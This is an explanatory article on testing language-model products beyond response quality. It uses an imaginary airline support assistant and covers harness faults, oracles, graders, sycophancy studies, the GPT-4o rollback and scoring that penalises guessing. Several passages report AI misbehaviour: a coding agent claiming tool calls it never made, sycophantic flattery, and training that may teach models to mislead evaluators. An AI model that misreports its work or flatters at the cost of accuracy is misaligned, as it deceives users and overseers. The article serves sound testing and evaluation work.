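# Test design for large language model products beyond response quality

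## The parts of a language-model product and the basic terms of testing

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece using probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Most people use one through a language-model product, which combines the model with the standing instructions, documents, tools, stored history, filters and servers through which users interact with it. Chatbots, coding assistants and customer-support agents are all language-model products. Testing a product means running it under chosen conditions and comparing what happens with a standard. The most familiar standard is response quality, meaning how fluent, relevant, helpful and plausible a single answer seems to a reader or rater. Once nearly every answer meets this standard, it no longer distinguishes a sound product from a faulty one. Testers then have to check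 other things, such as whether a fare rule cited in an answer exists and whether a promised refund reached the customer.

An imaginary airline puts a support assistant on its website. The assistant answers questions about fares and can issue refunds under a written policy. Any customer can get a full refund within 24 hours of booking. After that, basic tickets are nonrefundable, but flexible tickets stay refundable until departure. An employee must approve any refund above $500.

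### What happens when a customer asks for a refund

Suppose a customer messages an airline's chatbot to ask for a refund on Friday's flight. Serving software picks a machine that runs the model. A filter screens the message for abuse and attempts at manipulation. Other code then assembles the prompt, the full text the model receives. The prompt opens with the system prompt, the airline's standing instructions about tone, scope and rules. Retrieval, a search over the airline's documents, adds policy passages that look relevant. Memory supplies the earlier messages and perhaps notes from past visits. The prompt also describes the available tools, which are functions such as "look up booking" and "issue refund".

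The model now generates either a reply or a request to use a tool. The surrounding code carries out each tool request, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This repeats until the model generates a reply, which passes through another filter before reaching the customer.

Engineers call the code around the model the harness, and it can be large. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harness of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, has more than 196,000 lines. An agent is a product whose model acts through tools.

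### How each part can fail while the others work

The model can make something up. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex told a user that it had checked a web application. It said it had started the development server, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and inspected a request. The harness had no record of these tool calls, and the user had never given the agent permission to make them. The airline's assistant would make the same error if it confirmed a refund it had never issued.

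A bad system prompt can make a product fail even when the underlying model is sound. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X. Its maker, xAI, blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a subtler case. In April 2026 the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding product, that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after shipping it.

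The same product had a memory failure that spring. Engineers had written code to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the code run again on every later turn, so Claude Code kept working on a task while losing the reasons for its earlier steps. Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to reduce delays, but reversed the change when users objected. None of these changes affected the API, the interface through which developers reach the model directly, so a team that tested only the model would have found nothing wrong.

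Retrieval fails when the search returns the wrong text. If the airline leaves last year's policy in its document store, the model may summarise it accurately and still misinform the customer. Tools often fail at their connection to the model. *LIDL* (2026), which presents a method for locating such defects, lists incorrect parameters, misconfigured dependencies and failed executions. A filter can fail by letting an abusive message through or by blocking a refund request that mentions a death in the family.

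Server problems can degrade a model's output even when the model itself hasn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's responses in August and September 2025. A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, but after a routine load-balancing change it affected 16% in the worst hour. A misconfiguration put stray Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, in part because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes.

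Some faults come from how the parts interact. Chen and colleagues examined 3,037 actively discussed bug reports from four agent projects and found 255 faults that arose only when the code mishandled a particular model output. Of these, 71 were crashes, which anyone would notice. The largest group, 108, were silent errors, in which the agent ran normally and gave a fluent but wrong answer without any warning. To detect one, a user had to compare the answer with the tool log or the changed files. Because the sample includes only reports that drew discussion, it can't be used to estimate how often these faults occur in everyday use, but it does show that the final answer can be a poor guide to whether the agent worked correctly.

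### What ordinary software tests can still do

Much of a language-model product is conventional code, and conventional tests work on it. A unit test calls one function with a fixed input and compares the result with an expected value. For example, the refund function should return 300 for a flexible ticket that cost $300. An integration test joins components, such as the policy search and the code that builds the prompt, and checks what passes between them. An end-to-end test runs the whole flow, from the customer's message to the final state of the booking system. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB, 2018) defines a regression as a degradation in quality due to a change. Regression testing reruns old tests after a change to catch regressions.

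How far these methods apply depends on the layer. In *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply them directly to the outer shell of interfaces, tool modules and retry logic. In the middle layer, where code assembles prompts and tracks state, a tester has to judge meaning as well as logic. The model itself requires statistical evaluation. Ma and colleagues also stress that errors spread between layers. For example, a formatting mistake in the shell can produce a wrong prompt, which can then produce a wrong answer.

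A tester can test the code alone by replacing the model with a stand-in that returns a scripted reply, which makes every run repeatable. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines such stand-ins with recorded traces of the agent's steps. Its case studies suggest that these tests speed up fault diagnosis, but it includes no quantitative comparison with development without them.

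Developers leave much of this work undone. Xiong and colleagues examined ten large open-source agents and found that existing tests ran, on average, 44% of the lines of code that depend on the model's output, with a range from 5% to 93%. When they planted small artificial faults in that code, the tests caught about a third of them. Tests that the team generated exposed 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) found conventional tests in 137 of 157 open-source agent projects. Only 8 projects had tests for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the product reads) or similar attacks. Both studies cover public code, and commercial teams may test more.

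Even a full set of conventional tests covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. The bug that kept clearing Claude Code's reasoning got through code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour.

### The oracle problem

Every test needs an oracle, which is a way of determining the correct result. For the refund function, the oracle is arithmetic. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the "test oracle problem" as the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect for a given input. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to judge the result.

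Oracles are hard to find for language models. A question about changing a flight has many good answers, and a test that demands one exact wording will reject nearly all of them. The model also samples its words, so the same question can get a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Earlier messages and small differences in phrasing change the answer too. Terragni (2026) notes in *From Untestable to Testable* that, under these conditions, human labellers may not even agree on what a correct answer looks like. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that correctness in such systems is often "distributional rather than point-valued". A criterion therefore has to accept a range of good answers and reject bad ones, and a test's result becomes a success rate over repeated runs.

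Some requirements are easier to check than others, though. A tester can use the policy and the booking database to check whether the assistant was right to pay $300 to the holder of a flexible ticket, but has no comparable reference for whether it was patient enough. It helps to look for the checkable part of a vague requirement. For example, "be helpful about refunds" is too vague to test directly, but a tester can check whether the assistant declines a refund on a basic ticket after 24 hours and cites the right rule.

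The source of the oracle also matters. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, points out that a check based on a written specification can have the same syntax as one based only on a model's guess. An airline that has a language model write the expected answers may therefore end up testing its assistant against guesses. Written policies are a firmer basis, but they have gaps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that in a simulated flight-booking task, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test counted this as a failure.

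### Cases, trials, graders and outcomes

A test case is one defined input or scenario with a stated criterion for passing. For example, a customer who bought a basic ticket three days ago asks for a refund, and the assistant should not issue one. A trial is one run of a test case. The same case may pass on one trial and fail on the next, so testers run several. A grader is the code, model or person that applies the criterion and decides whether the trial passed. A language model used as a grader is called an LLM judge, and testers have to check its verdicts against human ones.

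The transcript is the full record of a trial, including messages and tool calls. The outcome is the state of the world after the trial. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's transcript ends with a confirmation message, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

One test case can have several graders. In an example from Anthropic, a frustrated customer wants a refund. Code checks that the support ticket is closed and the refund processed. It also checks for tool calls that verify the customer's identity, pay no more than $100 and send a confirmation, all within ten turns. An LLM judge then reads the transcript to assess whether the agent showed empathy, gave a clear explanation and agreed with the policy text it fetched. A rating of response quality would miss everything the code checks and some of what the judge assesses.

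An offline evaluation tests a product without real users, before or alongside release. An A/B test randomly divides real users between two versions and compares the results, such as the share of customers who get their problem solved. It measures how a change affects actual customers, but it needs enough traffic and takes days or weeks, and it exposes some customers to any faults in the new version.

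### Matching tests to risks

A team can choose among the many possible tests by starting from what could go wrong, as Zhou (2026) does in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*. The framework draws on published research and on Zhou's work with a knowledge-base assistant in a clinical research platform. It has six risk categories: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias and unfairness, instability under change, and adversarial misuse.

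Zhou then assigns tests for each category to layers of the product. The guardrail layer enforces limits on what the product may accept and produce. The orchestration layer builds prompts, runs retrieval and processes the model's output. The system layer connects the other two layers to the wider application, including what users see and what the logs record. The scheme has no separate layer for the model, which suits a company that rents its model from another company. The table below adapts the scheme to the airline.

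| Risk | Example at the airline | Kind of test | Main layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | The assistant invents a fee waiver | Questions with reference answers from the policy; comparison of each claim with the retrieved text | Orchestration |
| Inconsistent treatment | Two customers with the same ticket get different answers | Paired cases that differ only in name, group or wording | Orchestration, system |
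| Wrong refund | The assistant refunds a basic ticket after three days | Full scenarios in a copy of the booking system, with a check of the database | System |
| Leak of personal data | A customer obtains a stranger's itinerary | Fictitious records planted in the data, with attempts to extract them | Guardrail, orchestration |
| Harm in a long conversation | After forty messages the assistant drops a rule or encourages a distressed customer's bad plan | Simulated conversations of many turns | Guardrail, orchestration |
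| Attack | Text in an uploaded document orders a refund | Red teaming (a deliberate search for failures), then reruns of every successful attack | Guardrail, orchestration |
| Breakage after an update | A new model version stops asking for an employee's approval | A fixed set of cases run on the old and new versions | Orchestration, system |

The rows for wrong refunds and long conversations go beyond Zhou's categories, which mainly cover what an assistant tells its users. An assistant that can move money also needs a row for its actions.

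Zhou acknowledges that the framework has not been evaluated empirically across organisations and sets no metrics or thresholds. The airline can use it to choose which tests to write, but not to decide how many failures to tolerate. A single incident can also fall under more than one row. For example, someone who talks the assistant into an undue refund has both attacked it and caused a wrong payment, and a red team that reads only the assistant's replies could miss the payment.

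## Why ratings of answer quality miss failures

The usual argument for paying for tests beyond answer ratings has three premises. First, assistants are already almost as fluent as they can be, so fluency scores no longer separate good versions from bad ones. Second, raters and users reward confident, agreeable text even when it is wrong. Third, many failures don't show in any single answer. If all three are true, a high score for answer quality can't replace tests of accuracy, consistency or actions. The evidence is most mixed on how easily fluent text fools readers.

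### Fluency scores near their ceiling

*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on a task where a reader can check every statement. Each system received a few structured facts, such as a footballer's name and club, and had to express them in English. Two language models then graded the output by answering yes-or-no questions about its fluency and faithfulness to the facts.

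On one data set, all six systems scored between 0.90 and 0.97 for fluency, where 1 is perfect. Switching graders could change a system's score by 0.04, more than the gap between most pairs of systems, and the researchers drew no conclusion from fluency. Faithfulness varied far more, with between 2% and 23% of outputs failing at least one faithfulness question, depending on the system and the grader. Both graders did give the two least faithful systems the lowest fluency scores. But fluency scores of 0.94 for one system and 0.95 for another gave little sign that the first failed on more than twice as many outputs.

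The same thing happens to benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) uses a saturation index that approaches 1 as the differences between top models shrink to the size of the measurement error. The mathematics benchmark Math-500 scores 0.92 on this index, while TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scores 0.55 because the top models still differ by 6.7 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that the study found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks test knowledge or problem-solving, so measures other than quality ratings also have ceilings. If every version of the airline's assistant passes every refund case, those cases can still detect new failures, but they can't show which version is better.

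When answers get similar scores, people may still see differences by comparing them side by side. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model produce legal work at three deliberately different levels of quality for 30 tasks. When practising lawyers scored each document against a list of criteria, the scores barely matched the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.150 (1 would be a perfect match). When they instead chose the better of two documents, the correlation was 0.908, and the work took less than half the time. The lawyers picked the intended winner in only about two-thirds of individual comparisons, so the high correlation came from pooling many of them.

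A team whose scores cluster together can therefore learn more by switching to comparisons. Comparisons show which version people prefer, but that preference is a good guide only if people notice what is wrong with the text.

### Whether people notice errors in fluent answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with psychology students. The students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student.

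When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% of those with the reliable assistant ended up adopting its answer, against 61% of those with the unreliable one. In a second experiment, students weren't told the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%. The students felt unsure about these questions, which made them easy to sway. A later experiment used questions that students had answered correctly and with great confidence. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time still persuaded 48% of them to abandon the right answer. A rater without an answer key is in much the same position as the students who got no feedback.

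People resisted some falsehoods. In the first conversation, before the assistant had any track record, it persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. These students were confident about the questions discussed. When students were unsure, Jones and colleagues did not find that the assistant was more persuasive when it was right. This is a reason to have a fares specialist rate the airline's answers, though a specialist will also have gaps in their knowledge.

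Evidence is mixed on whether people recognise inaccurate medical advice. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people rated answers from doctors and from a language model. They gave the model's answers that physicians had labelled inaccurate about the same ratings as the doctors' answers. But in *But it sounded confident*, participants often recognised inaccurate advice, and accuracy affected their trust more than a confident tone did.

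The kind of error may explain part of the difference. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people had the most trouble detecting omissions in flawed chains of reasoning. A confident tone also made them less likely to detect errors. Participants who missed a flaw trusted the answer almost as much as they trusted a flawless one, so an error that a rater misses barely lowers the rating.

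Presentation also affects votes. On arena websites, users see two anonymous answers and choose the one they prefer. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses about 137,000 French-language votes, found that bold type and varied vocabulary had the most stable association with winning. A longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, so a preference for length isn't necessarily bias. Raters also penalise some faults they can see. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that they favoured longer answers but marked down those whose citations didn't match the reference list.

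### Why agreeable answers get good ratings

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different system prompts to create four versions of one model. An "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two others were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and a baseline had no special instructions. All four got 53% or 54% of the questions right on a general knowledge test. But when a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer on TruthfulQA, the objective version ended with 82% accuracy, the baseline with 60% and the strongly sycophantic version with 9%.

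Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction, with an average respect rating of 3.66 out of 5, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. The discussions concerned opinions and the accuracy tests were separate, so participants weren't choosing false answers over true ones. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked the objective version's manner. Neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the baseline, which already agreed with users often.

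Other experiments have found a similar preference. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

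The preference for validating answers is weaker in the data companies use for training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A team shouldn't assume that all sets of ratings favor flattery equally.

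Training on ratings may also make models better at misleading people, though this is disputed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that human raters, or a program that predicts their ratings, will score highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that evaluators' error rate when judging a model's answers rose after the model received this training, from 42.9% to 58.5% on questions about a story and from 31.3% to 45.7% on computer programs.

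Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The program that scored the answers didn't receive the story. The model could therefore learn to sound convincing but had little chance to learn to answer correctly. When they fixed these problems in one of the original paper's settings, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that optimising for user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products. But the original error rates are weak evidence about how ordinary training affects people's judgement.

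### Failures that no single answer shows

A message confirming a refund reads the same whether or not the money was paid, so even a perfect rater would miss a false confirmation. Some failures appear only when a tester compares answers. Naveed and Fain gave their four versions 1,591 pairs of posts, each pair describing the same personal conflict from opposite sides. The baseline told both sides that they weren't in the wrong in 25% of pairs, and the strongly sycophantic version did so in 63%. Each reply could seem kind and reasonable when read alone. Other failures appear only in longer conversations. The four versions looked equally accurate when they answered each knowledge question once, and differed only when a simulated user pressured them. A rater who reads one good answer also can't see how often the same question gets a bad one.

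The airline could give its raters more information, such as the tool log, the booking record and a second customer's conversation. That would expose many of these failures, but the raters would then be checking actions and consistency, which are the additional tests recommended here.

### What good ratings are still worth

One objection is that a company could buy a better model, because better models fail less often. In the fact-writing study, for example, Priyanka and colleagues found faithfulness failures in 2% to 10% of outputs from four recent general-purpose models, compared with 12% to 23% from two systems trained specifically for the task.

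The advantage looked smaller when people checked the outputs. The researchers examined 110 outputs from each of two systems and found failures in 14 from the specially trained system and 9 from the general-purpose model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The specially trained system garbled names and reversed relationships. The general-purpose model failed only by adding plausible details that weren't in the source. The automatic graders caught only one of the twelve such additions across both sets. A better model may therefore make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to detect.

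A model's average score is also a poor predictor of the quality of any particular answer. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used a language model to score the accuracy of answers from a large arena. More capable models were more accurate on average, but most of the variation in accuracy was between answers from the same model.

Ratings are informative when averaged, but individual verdicts are much noisier. In *RSI Arena*, human ratings of ten models correlated at 0.73 with the models' progress on benchmarks. *Search Arena* (2025) compared users' votes with experts' votes on 100 samples and found 68% agreement excluding ties, where chance would give 50%. In one data set that *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyses, two experts who judged the same pair of answers disagreed half the time. Averages over many ratings are therefore useful for choosing between versions,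 and a sudden drop in the average is a good reason to investigate.

The other objection is cost. Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time behind their 30 tasks at about $48,500. Automatic graders are cheaper, but somebody has to deal with their false alarms. In the fact-writing study, one grader flagged 21 of the 110 outputs from the specially trained system, and the human check confirmed only 11. A team with little time should start with failures that would do serious harm and that a reader of the answer couldn't see. For the airline, this means checking payments before clumsy formatting, which ratings will probably catch.

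### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update scored well on tests, and the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and encouraged some of their worst impulses.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviews a model before launch. Engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one candidate model. Offline evaluations measure its performance in mathematics, coding and chat, as well as its personality and general usefulness. Internal experts talk to it at length in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch, but at the time they focused mostly on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. For the most advanced models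 and for risky new features, OpenAI also tests for severe dangers and brings in red teams. Finally, a small A/B test records users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and how they use the product.

The April candidate included changes to how it used feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Training had therefore rewarded responses that users approved of, and the A/B test also measured approval, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too sycophantic.

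The offline evaluations of the candidate, called HH inside OpenAI, generally looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Four of them said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the two accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too quick to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were studying related problems,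 but its release process had no test for it, so the testers had no score to support their concerns. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the positive results and launched the model.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd praise. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

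OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over testers' vibe checks. The testers were right in this case. It also shows that a product can pass many tests and please its trial users while having a serious fault that no test targets. But one case doesn't show how often testers' impressions are right, and OpenAI hasn't published how many other updates felt off to testers and then turned out well.

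Testers may also have missed a problem in an earlier version. OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention any objection from testers to the March version. If testers often raise false alarms, a company that always follows their advice will hold back good updates. If they often miss problems, a lack of objections is weak evidence that an update is good. A company can begin to measure how often testers make each kind of error by recording each tester's verdict before launch and comparing it with the problems found afterwards.

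## Testing whether answers are supported and when the product should decline

Testers can check each factual claim in an answer against a document or record instead of relying on their impressions. They first need to distinguish four properties that are easy to confuse. A claim is plausible if a reader would believe it, and true if it matches the facts. It is supported if the documents given to the model back it up. Its confidence is fitting if the wording expresses no more certainty than the evidence justifies.

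Suppose a customer of the imaginary airline asks about a refund on a flexible ticket. The retrieval system returns the booking record, the current approval rules and, by mistake, last year's refund policy. The assistant replies: "Your flexible ticket cost $620. You can get a full refund up to a day after departure, and nobody has to approve it. The money will definitely reach your card within five working days." All four claims are plausible, but only one has the other three properties.

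| Claim | True? | Supported? | Fitting confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flexible ticket cost $620 | Yes | Yes, by the booking record | Yes |
| It is refundable up to a day after departure | No, only until departure | Yes, by last year's policy | Yes, given that document |
| Nobody has to approve the refund | No | No, the approval rules contradict it | No |
| The money will definitely arrive within five working days | Yes, as it turns out | No, the documents don't mention timing | No |

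The word "hallucination" obscures these differences. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods, which here include the claims about the deadline and the approval. The paper also notes another common definition, which covers statements with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. A team that checked grounding only against the supplied documents would count the claims about the approval and the timing, but not the deadline. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things.

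### How a support check works

A support check compares an answer with the documents that the model received. The checker, usually an LLM judge, first splits the answer into claims small enough to judge one at a time. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), each claim should be complete enough to verify, keep the qualifiers it needs, make clear what it refers to and add nothing new. "It is refundable" would be a bad claim to extract from the airline's answer, because it drops the deadline and doesn't identify the ticket.

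The checker then looks for a passage that supports or contradicts each claim. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs its judge to accept a paraphrase or a passage that implies the claim, but not one that merely shares a keyword with it. The judge may also accept a passage that gives one instance of a general claim, which is too lenient for the airline. Under that rule, "flexible tickets are refundable" would support the claim "tickets are refundable", which would mislead a customer with a basic ticket. The airline's judge should require a match on ticket types, deadlines and amounts.

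The last step is to count the claims in each category. *SAGE* (2026) presents a system that answers questions about ancient Chinese documents and labels each claim as supported, contradicted, lacking sufficient evidence or not applicable. The system then reports the rates of unsupported and contradicted claims and recommends whether to withhold the answer. In the airline's reply, the documents support two of the four claims, contradict one and don't contain enough evidence to judge the other. Reporting contradicted and unsupported claims separately helps because they suggest different repairs. If the documents contradict a claim, the model had the right passage and contradicted it. If they don't mention the claim, retrieval may have missed the passage, or no such passage may exist.

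A support check can't show whether the documents are right. The false deadline passes because last year's policy supports it, while the true statement about timing fails. To catch the false deadline, the airline has to compare the answer with the policy now in force or test whether retrieval returns the current version. Anthropic recommends checking that the sources are authoritative, not just the first ones the search returned.

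An answer can also pass a support check while omitting facts the customer needs. "Your ticket is refundable until departure" is fully supported, but the customer also needs to know that an employee must approve a $620 refund. Anthropic's remedy is a coverage check, which lists the key facts a good answer must include. The airline should update these lists whenever the policy changes. Finally, the judge can miss unsupported claims, as the automatic graders did in the fact-writing study by Priyanka and colleagues.

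### Scoring that makes guessing costly

Sometimes no document answers the customer's question, and the assistant should say so and offer to fetch an employee. To test this, the airline needs questions that the assistant can't answer. The airline can remove a passage from the document store and ask about its contents, or ask about something the policy never mentions.

The test also needs a scoring rule that doesn't reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers who use such scores to choose between models will favour the ones that guess. Giving a model search doesn't remove this incentive, because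 the model still scores higher on average by guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, *t*, and setting the penalty for errors to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's probability of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

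*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The expected score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9.

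Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that the American SAT once used. Kalai and colleagues suggested two changes to how researchers had applied such penalties to language models. The first was to state the confidence threshold for answering in the prompt, so that a single model can answer more or less cautiously as the task requires. The second was to add penalties to the benchmarks developers already care about, since a few specialised hallucination tests have little influence by comparison.

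The right threshold depends on the harm a wrong answer would do. The airline might set it at 0.5 for questions about meals and 0.9 for questions about refunds. Declining can also do harm, such as when a customer then waits twenty minutes for an employee. If those waits matter, the airline can give declining a small penalty instead of a score of 0.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in *Nature*, shows how much the scoring rule matters. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the same replies would average about −2.1 points for o4-mini and −0.5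 for GPT-5-mini.

They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its answers were consistent, and declined if they weren't. This reduced errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 for each error, the safeguard raised every model's score, and Gemini 3 Pro's went from 0.46 to 0.55. A team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard even though it reduced errors.

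### Whether models respond to the stated penalty

All four models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero without the safeguard, so it would have done better by declining every question.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found even less response in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They stated penalties from 0.1 to 100 points, and models barely changed how often they declined. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. The researchers then withheld any answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. But every score was still negative, partly because the models greatly overstated their confidence.

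This is a failure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated assistant reports 80% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time. Good calibration isn't enough to make a product reliable, though. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Testers therefore have to check both how accurate the product's confidence is and what the product does with it.

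A high rate of declining can also mislead testers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with a stated threshold of 0.75. On average, they declined 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, however, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have stayed level or gone up. The models had responded to the format instead of the threshold. Moon recommends reporting how often a model declines, whether its decisions follow the threshold, and which questions it answers.

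Moon also used questions with known answers to correct the model's confidence estimates, then applied a threshold outside the model. At a threshold of 0.5, this scored better than the added line. But when Moon made the corrections on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the outside threshold could do worse than the added line. The airline would therefore need to make the corrections using questions like those its customers ask.

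These results don't show that all models ignore penalties. Moon's models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and wording can change the result. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B rarely declined to answer with a prompt that had worked on GPT-4o. Of 20 paraphrases of that prompt, 13 made it decline more than 80% of questions at the highest threshold. Training may help too. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for teaching models to follow a stated confidence target, after an earlier attempt by other researchers had failed. A team should test the exact model and wording it plans to release, at more than one threshold.

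### Current results on factual questions

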